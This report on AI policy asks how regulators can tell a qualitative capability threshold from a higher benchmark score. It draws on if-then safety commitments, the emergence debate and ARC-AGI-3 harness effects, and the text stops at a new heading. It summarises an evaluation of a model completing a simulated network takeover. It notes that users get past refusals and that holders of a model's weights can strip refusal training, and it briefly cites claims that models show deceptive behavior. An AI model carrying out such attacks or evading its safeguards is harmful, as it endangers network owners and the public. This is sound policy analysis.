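# Qualitative capability thresholds in AI: how to tell a new level from a higher score, and when regulation needs a new approach

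## What capability levels, thresholds and regulatory approaches are

A capability threshold is a stated line between two levels of AI system, defined by what a system can do. Developers and governments set these thresholds in staged frameworks, which sort AI systems into ordered levels and often attach different duties to each. Some thresholds only separate a weaker system from a stronger one of the same kind, so a regulator can keep the old rule and tighten it. A qualitative threshold marks a difference in kind. Beyond it, a rule or safeguard that used to work no longer suits the system, and applying more of it does not help.

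The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, found a result that could be either a higher score or a new capability level. It had built a simulated company network and a 32-step attack on it, from first reconnaissance to full takeover, which it estimates would take a human about 20 hours. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, Claude Opus 4.6, a model from the American company Anthropic, completed 16 steps on average, and Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, averaged 22. The higher average is only a better score, but Mythos Preview also reached the last step in 3 of its 10 attempts, which no earlier model had done.

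This result could call for stricter rules or for different ones. Suppose developers must screen users' requests for help with hacking. If Mythos Preview is only somewhat better than Opus 4.6, a regulator can demand better screening. But if screening was good enough only because a skilled person still had to finish what the model left undone, the three completed runs are a serious problem for the rule, and the regulator may have to consider who should get the model at all. AISI's test does not settle which is the case. The test network had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so the result applies only to small, weakly defended networks that an attacker has already entered.

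### Terms for what a system can do

A capability is what an AI system can do when someone draws its abilities out well, whether or not anyone deploys it for that purpose. What a system achieves can depend on how it is set up. In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, Anthropic researcher Nicholas Carlini describes having 16 copies of Opus 4.6 write a compiler, a program that turns source code into something a machine can run. The copies did well on standard test suites but got stuck on the Linux kernel, because they all kept hitting the same bug and overwriting one another's fixes. Carlini then had an existing compiler, GCC, handle most of the kernel and left only some files to the new one, so that each copy could work on a different bug. The copies then produced a compiler that builds Linux for three families of processor, though it still relies on GCC in places. The model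 was the same throughout, so anyone who had stopped testing at the first arrangement would have underestimated its capability.

The previous model, Opus 4.5, had written a compiler that passed large test suites but could not compile any large real project. This is another job that one model left unfinished and the next nearly finished. But no rule depends on whether a model can write compilers, so a regulator has no reason to react.

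Levels are the ordered stages of a framework. In the earlier framework that Anthropic (2026) discusses in its post about version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, "ASL-2" named one set of required safeguards and "ASL-3" named a stricter set for more capable models. The Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) gives as an example of a threshold a model's ability to advise a malicious actor interactively, well enough that the actor has a substantial chance of producing and releasing a catastrophically damaging weapon. The wording describes what the model can help someone do and includes no test score.

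Scores come from capability evaluations, which test what a system can do. Nobody can test the weapon threshold directly by having novices try to build and release the weapon. Evaluators can approximate that test with laboratory tasks on a harmless pathogen, but these are slow and expensive. They can also have a human expert play a future model over a chat channel, to learn which steps are hardest and to collect questions for quicker tests. Most evaluations at the time of the Carnegie piece were simpler still, just questions about chemistry or biology. A model that does badly on these questions is probably far from the threshold, but a high score is only weak evidence that a model has reached it, because answering the questions is easier than helping a novice build and release a weapon.

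Uplift is how much more a person can achieve with an AI system than with the other tools available, so measuring it requires a control group. If 10 of 100 novices complete a laboratory task with a search engine and textbooks, and 25 of another 100 complete it with those tools and the model, the uplift is 15 percentage points, or a ratio of 2.5. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) proposes that regulators make a review mandatory when the ratio passes a preset value, or when a model shows capabilities that earlier generations lacked. The ratio is easy to write into a rule. The second condition is closer to a difference in kind, but it has no numerical threshold, so someone must decide what counts as new.

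A time horizon expresses capability as the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that a model completes at a stated success rate. A model with a two-hour horizon at 50% completes half of the tasks that take a skilled person two hours; how long the model itself runs does not enter into it. The success rate has to be part of the statement. Mythos Preview completed AISI's 20-hour attack 30% of the time, so on that task alone it would fall short of a 20-hour horizon at 50% and exceed one at 20%. (Evaluators estimate horizons from many tasks, never from one.)

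Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP, that a developer uses to train a model. A cluster of chips that performs 10^18 operations a second takes about 116 days to reach 10^25, the threshold in the EU's AI Act. This measure appeals to lawmakers because a developer can estimate it before the model exists, when there is nothing to evaluate yet. But it is a rough proxy for capability. AISI found that Mythos Preview kept getting further as it was allowed to process more text during an attempt, up to the limit AISI had set, and none of that processing counts as training.

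### The if-then form

Anthropic built its framework on the rule that if a system has a certain capability, a corresponding safeguard must be in place. OpenAI and Google DeepMind soon adopted broadly similar frameworks. The Carnegie Endowment adds that if the safeguard is not ready in time, the developer delays deployment or development itself.

In its weapon example, X is the ability to advise the malicious actor, and Y has two parts. The developer may deploy the model only where a determined user would reliably fail to get such advice from it, and may store it only where terrorists would be very unlikely to obtain the weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. Both parts are needed because users can often get past a model's refusals with the right prompts, and anyone who holds the weights can undo the refusal training entirely. Because evaluations are less precise than the threshold,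 the developer can also leave a buffer by applying the safeguards when tests suggest that the model is close to X.

This form of commitment appeals to people who disagree about whether and when the dangerous capability will arrive. Those who expect it soon can expect safeguards soon, while those who doubt it will ever arrive can expect to pay for little more than testing.

Anthropic credits its commitments with pushing it to develop better filters against dangerous biological and chemical content, but it found its thresholds far more ambiguous than it had expected. Its models came to pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer make a strong argument that the risk was low, but the results weren't enough for a strong argument that the risk was high. Anthropic calls this the "zone of ambiguity". It applied the safeguards anyway, as a precaution, and concluded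 that its uncertainty gave it a weak case for asking other companies and governments to act. Anthropic had an interest in this diagnosis, since the same post announced targets that do not bind it, but the biology example is specific enough to take seriously.

*Retroactive If-Then Commitments*, a forum post, makes a different criticism. It imagines a condition that someone might have written in 2020, that an AI exhibits what looks like deceptive or misaligned behavior, and argues that models have since met it or nearly met it. It concludes that companies should pause, because nobody knows which safeguards are appropriate. The post is weak evidence about real commitments because it invented the 2020 condition, but it is a fair illustration of what goes wrong when the condition (X) is loose ("what looks like") and the response (Y) is left blank.

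A company may also know which safeguards (Y) are needed but be unable to put them in place alone. Anthropic expects that some of the safeguards it had envisaged for its higher levels may prove impossible without collective action. If so, a rule that orders one company to supply them will fail however strictly regulators enforce it, and the problem lies in the wider regulatory approach.

### Four questions that describe a regulatory approach

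Writers on AI policy mean different things by "regulatory approach". In *From Principles to Rules*, Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) use the term mainly for how specific the requirements are, from a principle such as "AI systems should be safe and secure" to a rule that prescribes the exact test. In *A Comprehensive Review and Systematic Analysis of Artificial Intelligence Regulation Policies*, Wu and Liu (2023) separate the approach, which covers the regulatory bodies and their means of enforcement, from the rationale, which determines what deserves scrutiny. *Regulation's Four Core Components* (The Regulatory Review, 2012) divides any regulation into a regulator, a target, a type of command and a type of consequence.

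For deciding whether existing rules can cope with a new capability, four questions do most of the work: what the rules cover (a use, a model or a company), when the duty applies, who checks, and to what end. Timing needs a question of its own because a thief can take a model's weights before the developer releases anything. The answers for two quite different approaches look like this:

| Question | High-risk uses in the EU's AI Act | The Carnegie weapon example |
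|---|---|---|
| What do the rules cover? | A system in a particular use, such as biometric identification | A model, whatever its users want it for |
| When does the duty apply? | Before the system goes on the market, with monitoring afterwards | As soon as the model has the capability, even in storage |
| Who checks? | Often the provider itself, under the eye of public authorities | The developer, with outside testers or a regulator as possible additions |
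| To what end? | To protect people's safety and fundamental rights | To keep weapons expertise from spreading |

A single law can combine several regulatory approaches. The AI Act, for example, also imposes duties for general-purpose models with systemic risk. California and New York regulate the company, by requiring frontier developers to publish frameworks for managing catastrophic risk.

The choice of who checks compliance is tied to how specific the rules are. Schuett and colleagues argue that developers are best placed to invent safety practices but have incentives that conflict with the public interest, while regulators can judge a company's practices better than they can write detailed rules. They therefore recommend broad principles at first, close oversight by regulators and third parties, and more rules as knowledge grows. They concede that someone who rejects their assumptions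 might reasonably want more rules from the start.

### New settings, new instruments, new goals

People often call a large change in AI regulation a "new paradigm." The political scientist Peter Hall (1993) gives the phrase a more exact meaning in *Policy Paradigms, Social Learning, and the State*. He argues that any policy has goals, instruments for reaching them, and settings for those instruments. If the goal is to relieve the financial problems of the elderly, the instrument might be a pension, and the setting is the benefit level.

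Hall calls a change in settings alone a first-order change. British governments made such changes every year between 1970 and 1989 when they adjusted their budgets. In AI regulation, raising the training compute threshold above which extra duties apply, say from 10^25 to 10^26 operations, would be a first-order change.

Second-order change introduces new policy instruments but keeps the same goals. In 1971 the Bank of England moved from quantitative limits on bank lending to control mainly through interest rates. The prime minister then objected to the interest rates the Bank proposed, the money supply grew by 60 percent in 1972–73, and quantitative controls came back in another form. The AI counterpart is to add outside audits to a system that has relied on developers' own tests, with the same goal of keeping dangerous products off the market.

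Third-order change, or a new paradigm, is a change in the goals or the basic object of regulation, and the instruments and their settings change as a result. After Margaret Thatcher's election in 1979, inflation replaced unemployment as the main concern of British economic policy, and monetary policy replaced fiscal policy as the main tool. A comparable step for AI would be to move from making products safe to governing the pace of development. A developer whose model passes every test may release it and start on the next one under a product-safety regime, but might have to wait under a regime that governs pace, so that safeguards elsewhere can catch up. Changing a compute threshold or requiring more audits would not be third-order change as long as the goal remained product safety.

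Hall's account of how such changes come about suggests that test results alone cannot tell a regulator whether a new approach is needed. Keynesian economics could not explain why inflation and unemployment rose together in the 1970s. British governments responded with wage and price agreements, which failed, and the Treasury lost its near-monopoly of authority on economic questions. Most British economists were still Keynesian even then, but monetarism prevailed because a political party adopted it and won an election. Supporters of rival paradigms often cannot agree on which data would decide between them, because each paradigm explains the world differently. An evaluation may establish that a model can complete a network attack, but whether the state should therefore control the pace of AI development is a political judgment that depends on much else.

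Later scholars have disputed parts of this. Pemberton and Oliver, in *Learning and change in 20th-century British economic policy*, argue that a paradigm can fail without being replaced wholesale, and that a battle of ideas inside the administration may matter as much as a political struggle. Baumgartner (2013), in *Ideas and Policy Change*, found similar distributions of budget changes at three levels of aggregation, which suggests to him that a single process may produce all three orders of change. Both criticisms concern how policy changes, so the distinction between settings, instruments and goals can still be used to describe what has changed.

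*The Digital Gorilla* (2026) argues that AI policy has the features of a "paradigm crisis" because frameworks built around risk, rights or innovation all fit AI badly. They may fit badly, but new instruments might still fix that. A crisis in Hall's sense would require failures that the existing goals cannot accommodate.

### The order of the decisions

A regulator who learns of a result like AISI's must first decide whether the new capability differs from the old ones in kind or only in degree, because new settings within the existing rules can handle a difference in degree. If it differs in kind, the regulator needs a threshold, stated in words, that tests can provide evidence about, and must then judge from evaluations whether the system has crossed it. A system can cross the threshold while the existing rules still work, so the regulator should next check whether they have stopped working.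 If they have, there is reason to choose different answers to the four questions, perhaps including a different goal. The change must then be written into law, and the law should be in place before the next such case. Anthropic reports that its longer studies of biological risk take so long that more powerful models are available before the results are in, and a bill that waits for those results will arrive even later.

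## Deciding whether a capability differs in kind or only in degree

A regulator looking for a difference in kind will probably start with test scores, but these are a limited guide to whether the rules need to change. A capability that stays near zero through several generations of models and then suddenly appears looks like a new level, while a rise of a few points a year looks like more of the same. But a steady rise can make a safeguard useless, and all the safeguards may still work after a sudden jump in a score. Researchers have argued since 2022 about whether capabilities really jump in this way, which affects how much warning anyone gets.

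### The case for sudden abilities

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) calls an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, so that extrapolating from the smaller models' results would not have predicted it. The paper plots published results from several families of language models against training compute. On a set of short arithmetic problems, OpenAI's GPT-3 models scored close to zero across several orders of magnitude of compute, then their scores rose sharply at about 2 × 10^22 operations. Scores for Google's LaMDA models did the same at about 10^23. On MMLU, a collection of exam questions in 57 subjects, models trained with about 10^22 operations or fewer did no better than guessing, while models trained with 3 to 5 × 10^23 did much better.

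A score that stays flat as models grow may still rise at a larger scale. Even the largest GPT-3 model could not beat chance on Word in Context, a test of word meaning, and its developers suggested that the model's architecture or training objective might be the cause. Google's PaLM, trained with 2.5 × 10^24 operations, later beat chance without the proposed change of architecture. The earlier models had been too small, but their scores did not show this.

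### How scoring can create a jump

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, replied that many of these jumps come from how researchers score the answers. A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Developers track its loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability p that the model gives to the correct next token, so a higher p means a lower loss. Loss falls smoothly as models grow. For a model with N parameters, it is roughly (N/c)^α, where c and α are constants and α is negative. So p is roughly exp(−(N/c)^α), which also changes smoothly, rising towards 1 as N grows.

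Suppose a test gives a point only when all L tokens of the answer are correct. If each token has probability p of being correct, independently of the others, the chance of a point is p^L. For a long answer, this chance stays close to zero until p is high, then climbs steeply.

The same arithmetic applies to any task in which one failure ruins the whole. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turn it around and ask how long a task can be before the chance of finishing it falls to a given rate s. The answer is ln(s)/ln(p). For a task of 100 steps, and for a success rate of one half, the results are:

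| Chance that one step succeeds (p) | Chance that all 100 steps succeed (p^100) | Length of task that succeeds about half the time |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.003% | 7 steps |
| 0.99 | 37% | 69 steps |
| 0.999 | 90% | 693 steps |

Between the first and second rows, the system's errors fall from ten per hundred steps to one, and its chance of finishing rises from about 1 in 38,000 to 37%. Between the second and third rows, a test with partial credit would show a gain of less than one point, while the share of finished tasks would rise from 37% to 90%.

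Schaeffer and colleagues checked this explanation against real models. They took a list of claimed emergent abilities on BIG-Bench, a suite of more than 200 tests, and found that over 92% of the claims relied on one of two all-or-nothing metrics. One gives a point only if the whole answer matches exactly, the other only if the model puts the most probability on the right option. When they scored GPT-3's answers to multiplication and addition problems by the number of wrong tokens instead, the jump disappeared, although the answers were the same. They also asked many more questions and found that the small models sometimes succeeded, but too rarely for the earlier, shorter tests to detect. Finally, they deliberately produced a jump in image reconstruction by counting an image as correct only when the error was below a chosen cut-off.

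The point about short tests applies to safety evaluations. A system that completes an attack one time in 20 will fail ten attempts in a row about 60% of the time. If its successor is only slightly better but happens to succeed twice, it will seem to evaluators to have gained a new capability.

Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge the main limits of their reply. Errors on successive tokens are not independent, and they do not claim to have shown that language models cannot have emergent abilities. Wei and colleagues had anticipated part of the reply. They measured the loss on six of their tasks and found that it improved even in small models whose scores were still near chance. They did not think this fully explained the jumps, which also occur on classification tasks, where there is no long answer to get partly right. Schaeffer and colleagues can answer that multiple-choice scoring is all-or-nothing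 too. When they rescored LaMDA's multiple-choice results with the Brier score, which measures how far the model's stated probabilities are from the truth, those jumps also disappeared.

The assumption that every step is equally likely to succeed is also wrong, as Sinha and colleagues show. They gave models a list of words, each with a number, and asked them to look up one word at a time and keep a running total. Nearly all the models got the first step right almost every time, but even the best model in this experiment, Qwen3-32B, fell below 50% accuracy within 15 turns. When the researchers planted errors in the record of earlier turns, the models made more errors later on. Reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer, were not affected in this way. Without such reasoning, DeepSeek-V3 could not manage four steps in one turn, while R1, its reasoning version,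 could do more than 100. The formula therefore helps explain why long tasks become possible quickly, but it is a poor way to calculate when they will become possible.

### Jumps that better scoring does not remove

Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) found in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* that some jumps in performance remain even under a continuous metric, so scoring does not explain all of them. They trained more than 30 models of different sizes on the same mixture of text and compared their performance with their training loss on 12 sets of questions. On eight sets, performance improved steadily from the start. On the other four, which contained harder exam questions and mathematical word problems in English and Chinese, models of every size stayed at chance until their loss fell to about 2.2.

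For the exam questions, Du and colleagues also measured the probability the model gave the right option, a continuous metric, and the flat stretch remained. The Brier score did start to improve earlier, but they argue that a better Brier score does not always mean better answers. Even if they are right, the result looks more like a change in slope than a jump, because performance climbs gradually once the loss falls below 2.2. A regulator also could not write 2.2 into a rule, because the relation between loss and performance held for models that shared a training corpus, tokenizer and architecture, and another developer's loss is on a different scale.

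Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, think both camps missed something because they usually looked at one training run per model size. Training starts from random numbers, so two runs of the same design can turn out differently. They took two small Qwen models, randomized their final layers, and retrained each model 80 times on a mix of news text and exam questions. With 10% exam questions in the mix, the smaller model's runs split into two groups. One group never learned to give a valid multiple-choice answer, and the other did at least as well as guessing. Almost no runs fell in between, and the split remained under a continuous metric. All of the larger model's runs did at least as well as guessing.

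On this account, each model either has the skill or lacks it, so the jump is real. The probability of acquiring the skill changes as models grow, and in the experiments it mostly changes gradually. A plot with only one training run per model size will show a sudden jump or a gradual rise depending on luck.

The study also suggests a less exciting explanation for the jump on MMLU, one of the tests where Du and colleagues found that scores stayed flat and then rose. The models may suddenly learn how to answer multiple-choice questions rather than suddenly acquire the knowledge being tested. This can't fully explain the results, because the mathematical word problems are not multiple-choice, and scores on a reading test with much the same format as MMLU improved smoothly in the same experiment.

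*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence of what happens inside a model at such a moment. The researchers studied models with 14 million to 410 million parameters, trained from ten random starting points at each size. In one task, the model had to continue a sequence of digits that had begun to repeat. The probability it gave to the right digit stayed very low for much of the training, then rose sharply between one saved copy of the model and the next. At the same moment, the model learned which earlier tokens to attend to. When the researchers copied these attention patterns into the previous saved copy, it could do most of the task too. Larger models learned the patterns earlier and more reliably, and some small ones never learned them.

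This is good evidence that at least some abilities arrive abruptly, since the jump shows up in a continuous measure and the researchers could produce it by intervening in the model. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book-length theory of deep learning, uses similar criteria, treating a claim of emergence as stronger when it survives changes of metric, prompt and subset of questions, and when a mechanism explains it. But continuing a sequence of digits is a tiny skill, and the models were far smaller than anything a regulator would worry about. A capability such as running a network attack draws on thousands of such skills. If each arrives abruptly but at a different time, the overall capability could still improve smoothly.

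Researchers have not settled the question. *Agentic Large Language Models* (October 2026) still describes the suddenness of emergence as contested. Two practical points for regulation hold whichever side is right.

Schaeffer, Koyejo and colleagues (2024), in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, start from the observation that training loss is highly predictable while specific capabilities are not. So a capability may improve smoothly with scale even though nobody can predict the curve in advance. Someone has to test each new model, because a smaller model's failure is weak evidence about a larger one, and a model's training compute does not show which skills it learned.

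A regulator also usually wants to know about finished tasks. An attack that fails at step 99 may do no damage, so the all-or-nothing score that Schaeffer and colleagues say creates the jump can be the right measure of harm. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) likewise treats the dispute as partly about what a metric means for actual mastery of a task. Per-step scores give earlier warning because they improve while the completion rate is still close to zero, but on their own they can cause false alarms. Completion rates show when the danger has arrived, though a regulator who sees only those may be caught by surprise.

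### A steady index and a steep benchmark

The experiments above used mostly small or old models. Two records of recent frontier models show how much the apparent shape of progress depends on what is measured.

The research organisation Epoch AI builds its Epoch Capabilities Index from nearly 40 benchmarks. Since OpenAI released the first reasoning models in September 2024, the best score has risen by a steady 14 points a year, while models without such reasoning have improved by only 6. In an earlier analysis covering a longer period, Epoch AI estimated that the best score rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 afterwards, but warned that estimates for the years before 2023 are very uncertain. A change in method appears to have sped up progress, but the index shows no sudden jump to a new level.

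ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzle games from the ARC Prize Foundation in which the player gets no instructions and must work out the rules and the goal. People can solve all of them. When the benchmark launched in March 2026, the best model scored 0.5%. In early September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% under the same standard conditions, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. ARC Prize calls this "a noticeable step-function change".

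The increase was extremely fast, but the scores in between make it look less like a step. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 7.8% by July, and ARC Prize's page on Claude Opus 5, from the same month, lists that model at 30.2%.

A further part of the apparent leap came from the test set-up. A harness is the software that connects a model to a test and controls how the test is run, including what the model can remember from one move to the next. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the standard harness discarded Sol's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest moves when the record grew too long. Keeping the reasoning and summarising the old moves raised Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI has an interest in favouring the set-up that gives its model a higher score, but ARC Prize's own runs confirm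 that the change makes a large difference. Astra scored 99.9% with a harness of this kind.

Many people then compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that these scores came from different tests, and admits that the outlet had made the same comparison itself. With its reasoning turned off, Astra scored 96.7% in OpenAI's harness, 34 points higher than its score in the standard harness at full effort. A regulator who hears of a large jump in scores should therefore first ask whether both scores came from the same harness.

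ARC Prize also found a result that fits the work of Zhao and colleagues. Once a frontier model has understood how a game works, it usually plays about as efficiently as a person. ARC Prize had expected models to need many more moves than people even in games they could solve, and it called what it found "a more binary-like pattern". Within a single game, then, there may well be a real jump from not understanding to understanding. The overall score averages over many games, so how fast it rises depends on how quickly models solve more of them.

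The index and the benchmark are consistent with each other. The index averages nearly 40 tests, so it will hide a leap on any one of them. A benchmark like ARC-AGI-3 is likely to exaggerate leaps, because its designers chose games that people could solve and models at first could not. If the games are similarly difficult, a model that can solve one will soon solve most of them. Neither curve can show that a regulatory rule has stopped working, and few safeguards depended on models being bad at puzzle games. ARC Prize does not claim that Astra has reached human-level general intelligence, and it notes that the games have fixed rules and closed goals.

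### When a model on trend still needs a new policy

Claude Mythos Preview, by contrast, surprised few specialists but still worried governments. Dean Ball writes in *No to laissez-faire on AI, yes to a light touch* that it was "right about on trend" for its size and training compute, and that people had been forecasting expert-level hacking by AI for years. He gives no figures for the trend. Ball helped draft the Trump administration's AI Action Plan and opposes heavy regulation, yet he concludes that a laissez-faire approach is unlikely to work for such models. He proposes that the government require openness about the most serious risks and let private organisations verify developers' claims.

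A model can be on trend and still exceed what existing arrangements can contain, just as a river that rises by ten centimetres a day is on trend on the day it comes over the embankment. For everyone except forecasters, whether those arrangements can contain what the model does matters more than whether it was a surprise.

In The Regulatory Review's *Focusing AI Governance on Qualitative Capability Leaps*, Kevin Frazier, a fellow at Texas Law, proposes telling the two kinds of change apart by looking for a "threshold breach", where AI creates a qualitatively new threat. He argues that regulators should spend most of their effort on these breaches. He counts AI-designed pathogens and self-directing cyberattacks among them, but considers deepfakes, bias and misinformation familiar problems that existing law can handle with modest adjustments. He hopes this approach would spare what he calls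 "boring AI", such as scheduling software and tutoring programs, from rules that small firms can't afford to follow.

The principle is useful, but his definition does not fully separate differences in kind from differences in degree. He describes the new capabilities as ones that let malicious actors achieve what was previously "impossible or impractical". Making something impossible possible is a difference in kind, but a thing can become practical just by getting cheaper, which is a difference in degree. The same problem appears in his discussion of privacy. He first calls AI's ability to infer private facts a genuine breach, then concedes that reasonable people might see it as an intensification of an old problem. He answers that the principle should be a guide and not a rigid classification.

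### Four tests for a difference in kind

Four questions can help a regulator decide whether a capability differs in kind. Does it open a new pathway to harm? Does it open an existing pathway to new people? Does it replace a human on whom a rule relied? Does a safeguard now fail no matter how much of it is applied? The grouping is this report's own, though several of the cases come from Frazier. The last question directly applies the definition of a difference in kind. A yes to any of the first three is a reason to expect that a safeguard will fail, and a regulator can often answer those questions before any damage occurs.

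**A new pathway to harm.** An attack program that finds unknown flaws in each network it enters, and writes its own code to exploit them, would clearly create a new pathway to harm. Self-spreading programs have existed for decades, but each typically relied on flaws its author had chosen beforehand, so fixing those flaws stopped it from spreading further. Existing fixes would not stop a program that keeps finding new flaws. Evaluators would need to determine whether a particular system can do this.

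Inferences about private life are harder to classify. Frazier regards them as new personal data, as when a retailer works out from purchases that a customer is pregnant, or when search queries reveal a chronic illness. But retailers could make some of these inferences with ordinary statistics, and an observant shop assistant could make a few without any. AI has greatly increased the number of facts a company can infer and the number of people it can infer them about, which is a difference in degree as far as pathways are concerned.

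A capability can differ in kind because it lets new kinds of people take an action. Biological weapons are the clearest example. In Frazier's account, people without significant scientific training may become able to do what only advanced state programmes could do before. Who gains the ability matters more than how many do. Governments can watch the relatively few states that might build such a weapon and track what they buy, but they cannot watch everyone. Monitoring would still be the right control if the number of these states doubled, though it would be harder to run, but it would no longer work if anyone with a laptop had the ability.

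An uplift figure alone does not show whether a capability differs in kind or only in degree. If a model doubles the share of novices who complete one laboratory exercise, that may matter a great deal or not at all, depending on whether being unable to do the exercise was what kept them from making a weapon.

It is unclear whether AI changes ordinary cybercrime in kind or only in degree. Criminals with little skill could already buy attack software or hire someone who had it. A model that makes this cheaper will bring in more of them, but banks and police already face an indefinite number of attackers, and more of the usual defences may be enough. The change would be one of kind if the newcomers could do what only well-funded groups could do before. The operator of a small waterworks, for example, may have prepared for common criminals and reasonably assumed that no foreign intelligence service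 would bother with it, so a criminal with an intelligence service's abilities would be a new kind of opponent.

**A human the rule relied on.** Many companies require two employees to approve any large payment, because the second person may notice a mistake or refuse to go along with a fraud. Suppose a company lets an AI agent prepare payments and a second copy of the same model approve them. Every payment still has two approvals, but the second is no longer an independent judgment, because copies of a model tend to share its blind spots. Carlini, for example, found that 16 copies of Opus 4.6 kept running into the same bug. Adding more copies would not restore the independence. This is an easy case, and the model only has to be good enough at bookkeeping for the company to stop using people.

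Bias in hiring is a harder case. Frazier calls it an extension of an old problem, and he is right about much of it. American employment law covers practices with an unjustified discriminatory effect as well as intentional discrimination, so an employer cannot escape liability simply because a program made the choice. Regulators can demand more testing of such programs, which would tighten what they already do.

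But the old arrangements also relied on many different people making hiring decisions. If one manager turned an applicant down out of prejudice, she could try another company. If most large employers use the same model, she may meet the same prejudice everywhere, and checking one employer at a time may find only a small effect at each. How serious this is depends on how many employers share a model and how much weight they give it. Bias is therefore a difference in degree for the law that forbids it, and possibly a difference in kind for enforcement that deals with each employer separately.

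Consent is an easy case, because requiring more of it would not protect people from what companies infer about them. Privacy law has long relied on asking people before collecting their data. A company that infers an illness from a shopping list has not collected that fact from anyone, so asking more often, or explaining more plainly what it collects, will not help. People also cannot agree to disclose a condition they do not yet know they have. A law could instead limit what companies may infer, or what they may do with the result. In Hall's terms, that would be a new instrument with the same goal.

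This probably explains why Frazier could not decide about privacy. The change looks like an intensification because the pathway is old but much wider than before, yet it also looks like a breach because the main safeguard, the consent form, has stopped working.

Deepfakes, convincing fake recordings of real people, are hard to classify because they undermine some safeguards but not others. Laws against fraud and defamation apply however a lie is made. If there are more lies, the state can put more effort into enforcing the same laws, so Frazier's claim that deepfakes are only an intensification holds for these laws, but not for safeguards that worked because forgery was difficult. For example, a bank may recognise its customers by voice. Once a program can copy a voice well enough, asking for a longer sample does not help, because the program can supply that too. The bank has to ask for a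 different kind of proof, such as a code sent to the customer's phone. Similarly, advice to look for visible flaws in a video fails once fakes no longer have any.

Replacing a voice check with a code is cheap, so a difference in kind can be a minor problem. A tenfold increase in ordinary fraud would be a difference in degree, but it could ruin far more people than the loss of the voice check. Frazier tends to treat a difference in kind as a sign of importance, because he wants regulators to give most of their attention to whatever is new. Regulators can use the tests to decide whether to replace a safeguard or enlarge it, but if they also used them to rank problems by importance, they would neglect large harms that are already familiar.

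Sorting whole topics into new threats and old ones, as Frazier does, is risky because the same topic can be both. Deepfakes differ only in degree for a prosecutor, but in kind for a bank that identifies customers by voice. The regulator should first name the rule and then ask how the capability affects it.

### Drawing a line where there is no gap

All four tests are open to an objection about vagueness. Any number of systems could fall between one that gets 99% of its steps right and one that gets 99.9% right, and none of them is the first to differ in kind from its neighbour. There is also no exact number of new people at which a control designed for a few suspects stops being suitable. If no sharp line exists, calling something a difference in kind may just be a dramatic way of describing a large difference in degree.

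Legislators often deal with this problem by drawing lines on continua. The danger of driving increases gradually with speed, and people's judgment doesn't suddenly improve when they turn eighteen, but speed limits and ages of majority are still useful. The difference between 30 and 130 kilometres an hour matters even though the difference between 50 and 51 is trivial. A line is good enough if treating the two sides differently does more good than harm and legislators can say clearly where it is. Frazier's flexible guide is adequate for deciding what deserves attention, but a company has to know whether a legal duty applies to it.

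The comparison with speed limits is weaker for measurement. Police can measure a car's speed in a second, and an error of one kilometre an hour does little harm. Measuring a dangerous capability can take months, there are few systems to learn from, and a single error may do great harm. A developer may also be able to arrange its training or tests so that a model scores just below the threshold, whereas drivers cannot change their age to avoid a rule. So a threshold for AI needs a wider margin of safety than a speed limit.

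None of this addresses Anthropic's zone of ambiguity, where tests are inconclusive about whether a model has crossed a threshold, even if the threshold is definite. This problem is easy to confuse with vagueness. A legislature can end vagueness by choosing a point, but that doesn't make the tests conclusive.

When AI improves gradually, it is better for a regulator to compare each new model with the systems that existed when a rule was written than with the previous model. If each model is only slightly better than the last, comparing it with its predecessor will show a difference in degree every time, and the regulator will tighten the same safeguard year after year without ever finding a reason to replace it. For example, if a screening rule was written when models could complete 10% of an attack, a new model should be compared with the models of that time, even if last year's model could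 already complete 90%.

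## How staged frameworks define the step between levels

A regulator comparing a new model with the systems a rule was written for needs a stated line between them. Staged frameworks draw such lines by a score, by who does which part of the work, or by the harm a system makes possible, so the same level number can mean different things. In the standard levels for driving automation, a Level 3 car lets its driver stop watching the road. In a well-known set of levels for general AI, a Level 3 system does at least as well as the 90th percentile of skilled adults.

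### Who watches the road

SAE International, a standards body for vehicle engineers, sorts driving automation into six levels, from 0 to 5. At Level 1 the car controls either its steering or its speed. At Level 2 it controls both, but the driver has to watch the road constantly and step in when something goes wrong. At Level 3 the car does all the driving and watches the road under the conditions it was built for, such as slow motorway traffic. The driver may look away but has to take over when the car signals. A Level 4 car does not need anyone to take over within its conditions, and a Level 5 car has no such limits.

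The step from Level 1 to Level 2 gives the machine more to do but does not change the driver's duty, so a ban on reading at the wheel makes as much sense at Level 2 as at Level 1. At Level 3 the ban loses its purpose, and a higher fine would not restore it. The step to Level 3 is a difference in kind because the machine has replaced the human the rule relied on. Lawmakers then have to settle new questions, such as how many seconds of warning the car must give before it hands back control and who is liable during those seconds.

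A car's level depends on the job the manufacturer designed the system to do, not on how well it drives, so a good Level 2 car may crash less often than a poor Level 3 one. A carmaker can also keep a system at Level 2 by requiring the driver to watch, even if the car drives so smoothly that few drivers will. An AI developer could similarly keep a system at a lower level by requiring customers, in its terms of use, to check every action. A regulator who copies the driving levels should find out whether people actually supervise the system, and should set a separate standard for its performance.

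### Better than what share of people

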